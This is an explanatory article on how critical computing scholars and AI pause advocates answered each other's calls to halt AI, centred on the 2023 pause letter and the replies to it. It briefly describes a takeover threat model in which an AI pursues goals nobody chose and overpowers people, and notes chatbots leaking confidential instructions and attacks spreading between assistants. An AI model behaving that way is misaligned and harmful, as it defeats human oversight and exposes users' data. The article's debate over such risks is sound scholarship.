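# How critical computing scholars and AI pause advocates responded to each other's calls to stop

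## Two traditions of calling for a halt

Two groups with separate histories have called for a halt to some kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Critical computing scholars study computing as an exercise of power. They ask whom a system harms, who profits from it and whether it should exist at all, and over the past fifteen years they have built a literature on refusing systems they think should not exist. Pause advocates are people and organizations who want developers to stop work on the most powerful AI models, either for a time or until certain conditions hold. Many want this because they think advanced AI could kill everyone.

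Critical computing scholars call for refusal, a reasoned decision not to build, use or take part in a technology. People who practice refusal treat it as a political act, which distinguishes it from simply not using something. Pause advocates call for a pause, a halt to training more powerful frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) until a set period ends or stated conditions are met. The scholars write mostly about present harms, meaning those AI already causes, such as discrimination, exploited labor, surveillance, taken creative work and environmental damage. Pause advocates write mostly about extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. When the two groups clashed in 2023, the scholars accused the pause advocates of drawing attention, money and law away from present harms. That accusation, the distraction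 charge, is hard to understand without the older arguments behind it.

### Refusal in critical computing

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, often end a paper with "implications for design", which is advice on what to build for the people they studied. In 2011, Baumer and Silberman proposed in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* that the field should value the finding that a technology should not be built just as much, and gave designers three questions for reaching it.

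The first question is whether a low-tech or no-tech approach would work equally well. Someone had suggested mapping a garden with temperature sensors so that the tomatoes could go in the warm spots. Baumer and Silberman answered that gardeners have made such choices for hundreds of years, and that asking a neighbor leaves no broken sensors to throw away. The second is whether the technology would do more harm than the situation it is meant to improve. In one project they cite, churchgoers hesitated over a handheld device for taking notes during services because they worried about the "inner stillness" of worship. The third is whether a system solves the problem itself or only a version of it that a computer can handle. A carbon calculator can rank a hybrid car above a gasoline one, but it cannot weigh the pollution from the battery against the saved emissions, and it does little to prompt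 the user to consider a bicycle instead.

These are questions for a designer to ask before building. Baumer and Silberman had built systems themselves, and one of their closing recommendations is headed "Don't Stop Building". Their conclusion was the modest one that the field should build fewer systems and choose them better.

*Informed Refusal* (Benjamin, 2016) starts with the people whom doctors and researchers ask for permission. Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist, wrote the article about medicine and genetics, but scholars of data and AI soon took up its central idea. Informed consent requires doctors and researchers to explain what they propose and get permission first. Benjamin argues that because this procedure ties informing people to getting their permission, the explanation already favors agreement. She presents informed refusal as the missing counterpart, in which institutions explain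 what they propose and expect that people may well decline.

The argument rests on three cases. At an American sickle cell clinic, a grandmother, Sethe Hart, turned down every study that staff proposed for the fifteen-year-old in her care, partly because she had seen that other children who took part in clinical procedures were run-down. In southern Africa, geneticists who published San genomes in 2010 had ethics approval and the consent of individual participants but had bypassed the San councils. Three years later, council members met South African genome researchers at a workshop, where an elder opened a session with a prayer. A younger member declined to translate it because most of the English discussion had not been translated either.

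The third case shows where individual refusal fails. In 2009 the British border agency began a trial of DNA ancestry tests and isotope analysis on asylum seekers, to check which country they came from. Giving samples was officially voluntary, but the protocol allowed caseworkers to count a refusal against an applicant's credibility. The applicants could not safely say no, so geneticists, a journalist and refugee advocates objected on their behalf. Benjamin concludes that institutions must build the option of refusing into their own procedures, because otherwise the burden falls on those with the most to lose. Benjamin also denies that refusal is hostile to science, and warns against romanticizing it, because people can decline only what they have been offered.

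In August 2019 ten scholars met at the University of Michigan and carried the idea into data science. Their *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (Cifor, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) consists of ten refusals, each followed by a commitment. The group refuses the use of data about people in perpetuity and commits to laying data sets to rest once they no longer serve the people described in them. It refuses pervasive cookies and coerced permissions, arguing that not everyone can opt out without further harm, and commits to making "no" a real option online. The background note credits Indigenous feminist thinkers, among them Audra Simpson, for whom refusal is both a "no" to the terms a colonial state sets and a "yes" to a community's own authority. The refusals are principles that do not name a particular system or specify how anyone would enforce them.

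Campaigns against facial recognition won enforceable rules. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other departments from using it. The ordinance made it unlawful for any department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or information from it, but did not cover private companies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019). The airport and the port were also exempt, Ellis reported in *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*. The city's supervisors worried about false matches and racial discrimination. They also wanted residents to live "free of continuous government monitoring", a concern that better accuracy would not remove.

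The 2019 ban had little immediate effect on the police. MIT Technology Review noted that the San Francisco force did not use face recognition at the time, and that Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, had already proposed similar bans. The ban has not held up well. In March 2024 the city's voters passed Proposition E, which expanded police powers and removed limits on surveillance. By July 2026, 48 Hills, a local outlet that had supported the ban, judged it ineffectual in *What happened to SF's privacy culture?*

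### The argument of "Stochastic Parrots"

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors asked whether to build language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and how big is too big. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next or which are missing. These models were growing very quickly. BERT, in 2019, had 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, in 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and learned from 745 gigabytes.

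The paper began with environmental harm. Earlier researchers had estimated that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That figure includes an automated search through many model designs, and an ordinary training run of the period emitted far less. Training a single BERT model took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. More pointedly, Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair that people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan should suffer the climate effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

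Bender and colleagues next argue that more text does not mean more viewpoints. The developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gathered its training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Cleaning the data can narrow the range of viewpoints further. The developers of one large collection removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and so probably discarded much writing from online spaces created by and for gay and transgender people. Beyond a certain size, nobody can check what a collection contains, a problem Bender and colleagues call documentation debt.

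"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its claim that a language model produces text by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. The paper supports this claim with a theoretical argument that training on text alone teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning, and with experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from comprehension tests and found that the models had relied on them. Those experiments tested models far weaker than the ones of 2026, so they cannot settle what later systems do. The paper's arguments about cost, training data and accountability do not depend on the experiments.

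Accountability matters because readers find meaning in a model's fluent text and assume that someone stands behind it, although nobody does. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's automatic translation turned his Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper also warns of models that repeat stereotypes to the people those stereotypes demean, fill extremist message boards with synthetic recruits, and leak personal details from their training data. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru later founded, has since written that many of these harms came about, citing exploited workers who filter hateful content and an engineer who claimed that chatbots are sentient. DAIR is not a neutral judge of the paper, and two examples cannot show how common the harms are.

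"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was itself a call to slow down. It recommended that researchers collect only as much data as they can afford to document, which would in practice limit the size of models. It discussed a future in which "the field backs off from the path of ever larger LMs" (language models) and considered the objection that some people would lose by this, since larger models had helped to improve speech recognition and with it automatic captions for deaf people. It replied that larger models are probably not the only way to improve captions. If they proved necessary, society could treat them as a technology with both good and dangerous uses and guard against the dangerous ones, for instance by watermarking synthetic text. The paper addressed its recommendations to fellow researchers, who were free to ignore them, and proposed no moratorium, date or regulator.

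They added that a sober account of what language models can do would help to reduce hype. Critics have since come to use "AI hype" for claims that inflate what AI systems can do, applying it to fearful claims as readily as to hopeful ones.

### Refusing generative AI in universities

By 2025, software updates and campus contracts had put many of the generative AI systems that scholars had criticized onto their own office computers. On 27 June 2025, Felienne Hermans, Iris van Rooij and other academics sent an *Open Letter* (2025) to the boards of the Dutch universities. They opposed the spread of "so-called 'AI' technologies", declined to condone their uncritical use by students, staff or leadership, and asked the universities to reconsider their financial ties to AI companies. In a later position paper, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, Hermans and van Rooij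 complained that universities did not treat rejecting AI as a valid position. They compared the spread of AI with that of tobacco, combustion engines and social media, which scientists had helped along or watched without protest.

The Dutch letter objects to uncritical use of AI, which leaves room for critical use. *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025), published nine days later by an international group of teachers, leaves almost no room for any use. It contains eight pledges. The signatories will not use generative AI to mark work, give feedback or design any part of a course. They will not promote institutional products built on models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or rewrite curricula to include the tools in the name of "AI literacy", and they will honor students' right to refuse. Their reasons include exploited labor, pirated creative work, bias,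 emissions, emotional dependence on chatbots and insufficient evidence that the tools help students learn. They also refuse to contribute to the narrative that a coming "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, will make human intellectual work obsolete.

By 29 November 2025 the letter had 1,189 signatures, 1,061 of them verified. That is a tiny share of the world's teachers, but the count leaves out any who abstain without signing. Support extended beyond those who abstain. Furze (2025), who uses AI and teaches others to use it, did not sign, but *The Right to Resist* defended educators' right to make the pledges. The American Association of University Professors lists the letter among its AI resources, on a page that also explains why it fights uncritical adoption.

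Bender returned to the theme on 10 February 2026 in a University of Washington lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, urging humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in teaching and research. Bender treats "AI" as a marketing term for unrelated products, so the success of protein-folding models lends undeserved credit to text generators. Bender also argued that each time someone refuses, it becomes easier for that person and others to refuse in future. Bender quoted writing teachers who insist that they refuse because of their expertise in how writing works, not because they fear change.

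Such statements came quickly that spring. On 27 February, *Manifesto for a Human(e) Future* (2026) opposed the uncritical use of generative AI in university teaching, research and administration, and called for limits on investment and use. In early March, AcademicJobs reported, a resolution by the Conference on College Composition and Communication, a leading American body for writing teachers, gave new momentum to members who want to opt out. Later that month, more than 350 people signed a letter demanding that the University of Edinburgh end its partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to *Edinburgh staff urge university to ditch OpenAI deal* (2026) in Times Higher Education, they objected to the company's links to the US military and to tools they saw as meant to replace knowledge workers. The Edinburgh demand is narrower and easier to check than the teachers' pledges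 because it concerns one contract that was about to expire.

### Loss of control and the proposal to slow down

The second tradition grew out of concern about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. From the 2000s on, writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky persuaded a growing circle that building one could end in catastrophe. The argument starts from how developers make modern AI. They train a system by adjusting an enormous number of connections until it performs well, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and they cannot tell from the result what it will aim at. If such a system pursues goals, they may be goals that no one chose. If it is also far more capable than people, it can prevail when its goals conflict with theirs, and people may have no chance to correct the mistake. Alignment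 research tries to prevent this by making an AI's goals match the intended ones.

Some of those who worry about extinction are longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. On that view, extinction is uniquely bad because it prevents all later generations from existing. But people can fear extinction without being longtermists. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, pointed out that if the danger falls within our own lifetimes, building a dangerous AI system is bad for any individual, including the builder.

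Katja Grace, a researcher at the project AI Impacts, published the essay on 22 December 2022 as a criticism of this same circle. By her account, people who thought AI might kill everyone had spent a decade and a half trying to design a safe superintelligence first. When others suggested simply not building the dangerous kind, they replied that coordinating so many people was impossible. Grace found it odd that people so ambitious about engineering were so timid about politics. "Slowing down" in the essay covers a general drop in the speed of progress, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. The halt is closest to what pause advocates later demanded, and Grace allowed that it might be permanent for an inherently unsafe system.

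Grace answered the claim that technology cannot be stopped with cases in which people had stopped it or greatly slowed it: human cloning, geoengineering, and early recombinant DNA experiments, on which biologists organized a moratorium. Grace also acknowledged that such restraint can do harm. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list leaves out technologies that spread despite opposition.

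The hardest objection was the arms race argument that if careful developers slow down, reckless ones or a rival country will build advanced AI first. Grace replied with a simple game in which two sides each choose to build or to pass. A side that builds loses 1 unit, and if it builds alone, it takes everything the other side has, worth 10. If building destroys the world, both sides lose 10, and builders also lose their 1. The result depends on how likely destruction is. The table shows one side's expected payoff from each choice.

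| Chance that building destroys everything | If the other side passes | If the other side builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | build 9, pass 0 | build −1, pass −10 | always build |
| 50% | build −1, pass 0 | build −6, pass −10 | do what the other side does |
| 100% | build −11, pass 0 | build −11, pass −10 | never build |

Only the top row is an arms race in the usual sense. In the middle row, neither side has a reason to change course if both pass, so the task is to reach that outcome together. If *p* is the chance of destruction, building alone gives 9 − 20*p*, which is better than passing when *p* is below 45%. Building against a rival who builds gives −1 − 10*p*, which is better than the −10 from passing when *p* is below 90%. When *p* is between 45% and 90%, each side does best to copy the other.

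Grace stressed that the numbers are made up, and the result depends a good deal on them. The essay cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10%. With the payoffs above, both sides should race at that level of risk. But losing everything is surely worse than ten times the cost of building. If extinction is a loss of 1,000 units instead of 10, the lower threshold drops below 1% while the upper one stays at 90%, and the researchers' estimate falls in the range where each side should copy the other. The game undercuts the assumption that racing is always rational, though it cannot prove that restraint is safe. Its outcome depends heavily on what each side believes about the other.

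Other objections came from within the AI safety community. Yudkowsky argued that if the leading laboratories held back, someone else would destroy the world a year or two later. Grace thought even a short delay worth having, because safety research continues, political relations shift and public opinion can turn within weeks, as it did in February 2020. Some feared that campaigning for a slowdown would betray friends at the AI companies. Grace answered that those friends do not want to destroy the world either, and have no moral right to endanger it. Many insiders also thought the public impossible to convince. Grace offered anecdotal evidence against this, having raised the subject with Uber drivers for years and found them easy to talk to, with worries closer to killer machines than to biased algorithms.

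Grace concluded that some attempt to slow AI was probably a good idea, and that people should certainly stop dismissing the thought. Three months later, an open letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months.

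## The March 2023 letter and its rejection by researchers it cited

The open letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technologies, released it on 28 March, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. Criticism began on the day of its release. Some of it came from the scholars whose paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is the first work in the letter's footnotes.

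### What the institute asked for

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the institute called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, so that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute said it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general, and that developers could go on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal".

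The letter is less clear about how the pause would end. The institute asked for at least six months but did not explain what should happen if the protocols were unfinished by then. Elsewhere in the letter, it set a much more demanding condition, that developers should build powerful AI only once people are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, with greater confidence required for larger possible effects. A reader could take the letter as a request for either a short pause or one of unknown length.

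The institute's main reason for a pause was an "out-of-control race" to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control. It wrote that current systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". The letter never uses the word "extinction", but it asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilization. It argued that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions. It quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review before training, and limits on the growth of computing power, might become important "at some point", and said that point had arrived.

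To show that a halt was possible, the institute wrote that society had paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning, changes to the human germline, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics. Besides the pause, it asked for new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks and other ways of tracing synthetic media, auditing and certification, liability for "AI-caused harm", public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption AI would cause.

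The letter had more than 1,800 signatures by Friday, 31 March. The institute counted 27,565 by 5 May and later 31,810. PC Gamer reported in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* that some early signatures were false, including those of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping. The institute then began to verify new names. Genuine signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the robot ethics professor Alan Winfield also signed, as did the chief executives of Stability AI, which makes image generators, and Getty Images, which sells photographs.

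### Bender's thread and the joint statement

Emily Bender, one of those scholars, went through the letter almost line by line in a Twitter thread. She began with the footnote, which cited her paper as evidence that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks, but the paper is about language models and does not claim that they have such intelligence. Bender agreed with the letter that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race, but rejected its suggestion that anyone had built a "digital mind" or was building one.

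Bender also disputed that the creators could not control their systems. She wrote that OpenAI could control ChatGPT by not offering it to the public as a source of information. Researchers had open questions about how neural networks turn inputs into outputs, but they could study them much better if companies disclosed their training data and model designs. The institute supported its "human-competitive" claim with OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and an enthusiastic paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's backer. Bender treated both as promotion.

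Emily Bender welcomed the one about propaganda among the Future of Life Institute's four questions and called the rest "unhinged", a word that Reuters quoted in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Of the qualities the letter wanted in AI systems, she thought "accurate", "transparent" and "interpretable" made sense, while her view of "safe" depended on what the institute feared. She considered "aligned" a codeword for fantasies about artificial general intelligence and thought "loyal" suggested a being with feelings.

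She agreed more often on policy. She supported mandatory watermarking and wanted people to always know when they were looking at synthetic text or images. She also supported liability, but objected to the phrase "AI-caused harm" because it hides the people who decide to deploy a system. She wanted public research funding, but prioritizing fields that study the effects of these systems over technical safety research.

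On 31 March, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a joint statement through DAIR, Gebru's research institute. They wrote that they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and had proposed some of them two years earlier, but that these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They said the letter ignored three kinds of harm: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to enrich a few, synthetic media reproducing oppression and damaging the information people rely on, and power becoming concentrated in very few hands.

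In the letter, the institute asked about machine-made propaganda and objected to leaving decisions to unelected technology leaders, so the complaint that the letter addressed none of these harms is overstated. But the letter does not mention discrimination, the workers who label and filter data, the artists whose work companies took, or energy use.

The statement also addresses who should decide, a question Bender had barely touched. Gebru and colleagues agreed with the letter that technology executives should not, but they also ruled out academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley who were enjoying an "AI summer", the institute's phrase for a long period of benefits. They wanted the people most affected by AI systems to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatized by filtering model outputs, artists, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills.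 Under the letter's proposal, the laboratories and independent experts would write the protocols.

In their statement, they neither asked the laboratories to continue nor defended training larger models. They described the race as a set of decisions driven by profit, not a fixed path on which only the speed can change. Their 2021 paper had urged researchers to limit the size of models. They rejected the institute's reasons for a halt and its choice of people to supervise one, but left open whether a halt would be good.

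Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google and was now chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made a more practical objection. She told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The letter contains no measure of power, and computing power used in training, number of parameters and test scores would each set a different threshold. OpenAI had also kept the details of GPT-4 secret, so outsiders had no figure to compare a new model with. This was a serious defect in a proposal for a pause that others could verify, but the institute could have fixed it by specifying an amount of computing power.

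Another researcher cited in the footnotes, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, agreed with some of the letter but not with its use of her work. Her paper argues that AI already in use could worsen existential threats by influencing decisions on climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she said. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that when the institute cites researchers, it claims only that they endorse the sentence that cites them, not the whole letter. That defense does not work for "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", because its authors disputed the sentence that cited it.

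The objectors had written two of the twelve works in that footnote. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who co-wrote another, stood by the letter. Russell and Tegmark, whose books are also in the footnote, had signed it.

### Hype and distraction

The fullest version of the hype charge at the time came from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who published *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* on their site, AI Snake Oil. They pointed out that the institute had taken OpenAI's word for GPT-4's abilities. Much of the excitement about the model came from its scores on tests designed for people, such as the bar exam, which are a poor measure of how useful a program will be at work. Narayanan and Kapoor called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that helps a company sell its products by portraying them as far more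 powerful than they are.

Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, used the same argument two months later against a one-sentence statement on "the risk of extinction from AI" that hundreds of industry leaders had signed. In the Popular Science article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Baker called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". DAIR reissued its March statement the same day.

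The critics' claim about AI's abilities has not held up. In March 2023 the institute had thin evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and the critics were right to point out where that evidence came from. Models have since improved, and the description now fits a great deal of intellectual work. This does not show that they have minds, and a company can profit from an accurate warning as well as from an inflated one. But critics in 2026 can no longer dismiss the risks of very capable AI by saying that no such AI is in sight.

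The distraction charge assumes only that attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, and does not depend on any estimate of AI's abilities. Mitchell made the moral argument to Reuters: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Narayanan and Kapoor supported the charge by pairing each of the letter's fears with a present problem. The institute feared floods of deliberate propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the hard part of a disinformation campaign had always been spreading false text, not producing it, and that careless reliance on AI did more damage. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles on financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them.

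The institute also feared that AI would make all jobs obsolete. Narayanan and Kapoor saw AI moving power from workers to companies. They cited as examples artists whose pictures had been used to train image generators without payment or credit, and workers who had earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic material for ChatGPT. In response to the fear of losing control of civilization, they pointed to how easily users had made chatbots leak confidential instructions. They warned that once companies connected chatbots to email and other services, attackers could steal personal data or spread self-copying attacks from one assistant to the next.

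These examples show that the institute chose the more dramatic version of each problem. They do not show that the dramatic version is false, or that concern about it took anything away from the less dramatic one. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "sci-fi worries" had "sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources", but they offered no figures, and researchers only later tried to measure the effect. Tegmark, the institute's president, did give the critics some support. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes a 2023 interview in which Tegmark, asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, answered that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter".

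Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the pause itself. They argued that halting new development does nothing about systems already in use. They proposed taxing AI companies to fund the arts as one way of repaying artists. They thought that a "containment mindset" borrowed from nuclear weapons could not work for a technology that was cheap and getting cheaper. A 4-gigabyte version of a Meta model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 laptop. They wanted governments to use product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for search, personal assistants and medical programs.

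The point about deployed systems is correct, since the institute's pause would have left every existing product on sale. The laptop example is a weaker argument against the letter. It shows that nobody can recall a small model after its release, but the institute wanted to stop the training of models larger than any on the market, and it asked governments to track the large pools of computing power that such training needs. Whether governments could do that is a different question from whether they could police laptops.

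### Who is responsible

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors argued that the letter's wording shifted responsibility from people to machines. The institute had written of harm that AI causes, disruptions that "AI will cause" and systems that their own creators cannot control. Bender and her colleagues repeated their 2021 warning that such language makes readers imagine a sentient being behind synthetic media, and added that it "misattributes agency". They wrote that the builders of these systems are accountable, not the artifacts, and that companies should be responsible for making their tools safe and for what those tools produce. They also wrote, in a line that DAIR placed at the head of the statement, that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

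They objected on the same ground to the advice that society should "adapt" to AI. Adapting implies that people cannot control the technology, and they thought people should build machines that work for them instead of rearranging society to suit machines. Gebru repeated the point in May, when she described the AI boom to Fortune (2023) as a gold rush and said that "it's humans who decide whether all this should be done or not". She did not expect companies to regulate themselves without outside pressure.

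The institute did less to shift responsibility from people to AI than the critics suggested. In the letter, it told laboratories that they were choosing to race and could choose to stop. A system's unpredictability doesn't excuse its developer either. Someone who keeps a dangerous animal is responsible for what it does precisely because nobody can predict it. A person could therefore believe that future AI may act against its makers' wishes and still hold the makers liable for the result. The critics' complaint is strongest against the demand for liability, since the institute did not state who should pay. A developer, a company that builds a product on the developer's model and an ordinary user might each argue that "AI-caused harm" was someone else's responsibility.

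### Longtermist motives and the "TESCREAL bundle"

Finally, Gebru and colleagues criticized the institute itself as a longtermist organization, aligned with a future in which enhanced "posthumans" colonize space and create trillions of digital people. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI does now. They were also appalled that the footnote on paused technologies gave eugenics as an example of "potentially catastrophic effects". Eugenics, they wrote, began in the nineteenth century, has already done real damage and continues today.

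Elon Musk's funding of the institute strengthened their suspicion. The Musk Foundation gave it about 3.5 million euros in 2021 and was its largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer. Musk had given 10 million dollars in 2015 and served as an external adviser, Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, so some people suspected him of trying to slow a competitor. Tegmark called the idea "quite hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter.

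None of this settles whether the letter was right. Mitchell worked for an AI company with its own interest in how governments regulate models, but readers can judge her point about the missing threshold without knowing that. Funding does help explain why one group's worries reached newspapers and ministers faster than another's.

Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, developed the suspicion about motives into a theory in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are beliefs about enhancing human beings, spreading posthuman minds through space and creating a superhuman intelligence. Rationalism is a community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky and aims to reason better. Effective altruism is a movement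 that uses evidence to do as much good as possible.

Gebru and Torres asked why artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a goal on which companies spend enormous sums. They attributed this to the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies, which they traced to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, including its ideas about measuring and improving intelligence. As a result, they argued, racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes remain common in the movement to build AGI. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, members of this movement build systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power, and use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability. Gebru and Torres also linked the hope of utopia to the fear of apocalypse, because a technology powerful enough to bring about one could bring about the other.

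If that is right, people racing to build AGI and people who want to pause belong to the same camp and disagree about timing. The letter gives this reading some support, since the institute promised a "flourishing future with AI" and never suggested abandoning powerful systems for good. Gebru and Torres went further, urging researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols and not to attempt an all-purpose system at all. A laboratory that followed their advice would give up its main project, not just delay it as the letter asked.

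The best objection is that a belief's origins don't determine whether it is true. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the intellectual ancestry and motives of everyone who warns of extinction, an AI system with superhuman abilities and goals that nobody chose might still be dangerous, because its behavior does not depend on who predicted it or why. The blog essay *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of this error, known as the genetic fallacy, and compares it to calling someone a eugenicist because their great-great-grandfather was one. Motives do matter to someone who believes in extinction risk only because certain experts do. That person should believe it less on learning that those experts have a stake in the claim. But losing a reason to believe the claim is not a reason to think it false, and that person still has to examine the arguments.

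Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with links to effective altruism, argues that the TESCREAL ideology does not predict what people want. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause on AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths, yet Torres and Gebru count both as believers. Torres, who rejects the whole bundle, supports a moratorium that might be permanent. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because someone who expects AI to threaten extinction within thirty years will worry about it with or without longtermism. Katja Grace had made a similar point about self-interest three months before the letter. Brennan concedes that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share, such as that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread across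 the stars.

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) tried to keep what is sound on each side by borrowing a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls. A concept is a general idea that many people can accept, such as justice, and a conception is one group's detailed version of it. The ideas that critics attack under the TESCREAL label belong to one conception of AI safety, in which AGI has a grand role in human history. People can reject that conception and still accept the general concept of AI safety. Bristow and colleagues also noted that the critics said they were unsure how many AI developers hold these views.

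Silva was still using this argument in November 2026 to explain why AI safety researchers rarely study harm to Black people. Silva and Oduro used a language model to help sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, passing the share on ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

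Part of that gap comes from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. They defined ethics papers as research on harms to people and groups, and safety papers as research on aligning or securing highly capable systems, so a paper about discrimination would normally count as ethics. The sorting less easily explains why only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities, since safety measures such as content filters can themselves treat racial groups unequally. These counts are good evidence that the field neglects race, but they cannot show that eugenics is the cause.

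### How far the policy lists overlapped

Motives aside, the institute and its critics wanted several of the same laws. The table compares the letter with the joint statement of 31 March.

| Measure | The letter | The joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Marking synthetic media | Watermarks and tracing of origins | Agrees, and wants it always to be clear |
| Liability | For "AI-caused harm", without naming who pays | Builders answer for what their products produce |
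| Openness | Outside audits and more transparent systems | Companies must disclose training data and model designs |
| Regulators | New authorities dedicated to AI | Rules that protect rights, with no new authority named |
| Computing power | Governments track large pools of it | No proposal |
| Labor | Institutions to cope with disruption | Rules against exploitative practices |
| Training beyond GPT-4 | Halt for at least six months | No position |

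The two documents directly conflict on very little. In most rows, both ask for government action but differ over how specific it should be or whom it should protect. The demand to disclose training data would have helped the institute, because no one can verify a pause on secret models. Bristow and colleagues found that the two camps backed many of the same policy proposals, and traced much of the quarrel to disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with the letter more than the joint statement did. They called broad moratoriums counterproductive and wanted governments to regulate products instead of the training of models.

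In June 2023 the community around the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main academic meeting on the social effects of computing, published a short statement. It welcomed "the growing calls" to develop AI in the public interest and criticized nobody. Its signatories stressed harm from systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", such as algorithms that wrongly deny people health care and language models that worsen manipulation. They wrote that their research shows how to "design, audit, or resist" AI systems. The Future of Life Institute had asked in its March letter for time to develop safeguards, and the FAccT community replied that policymakers already had tools and should use them. The two groups disagreed about whether regulators need a pause before they can act, but a pause would not prevent regulators from using the tools they have.

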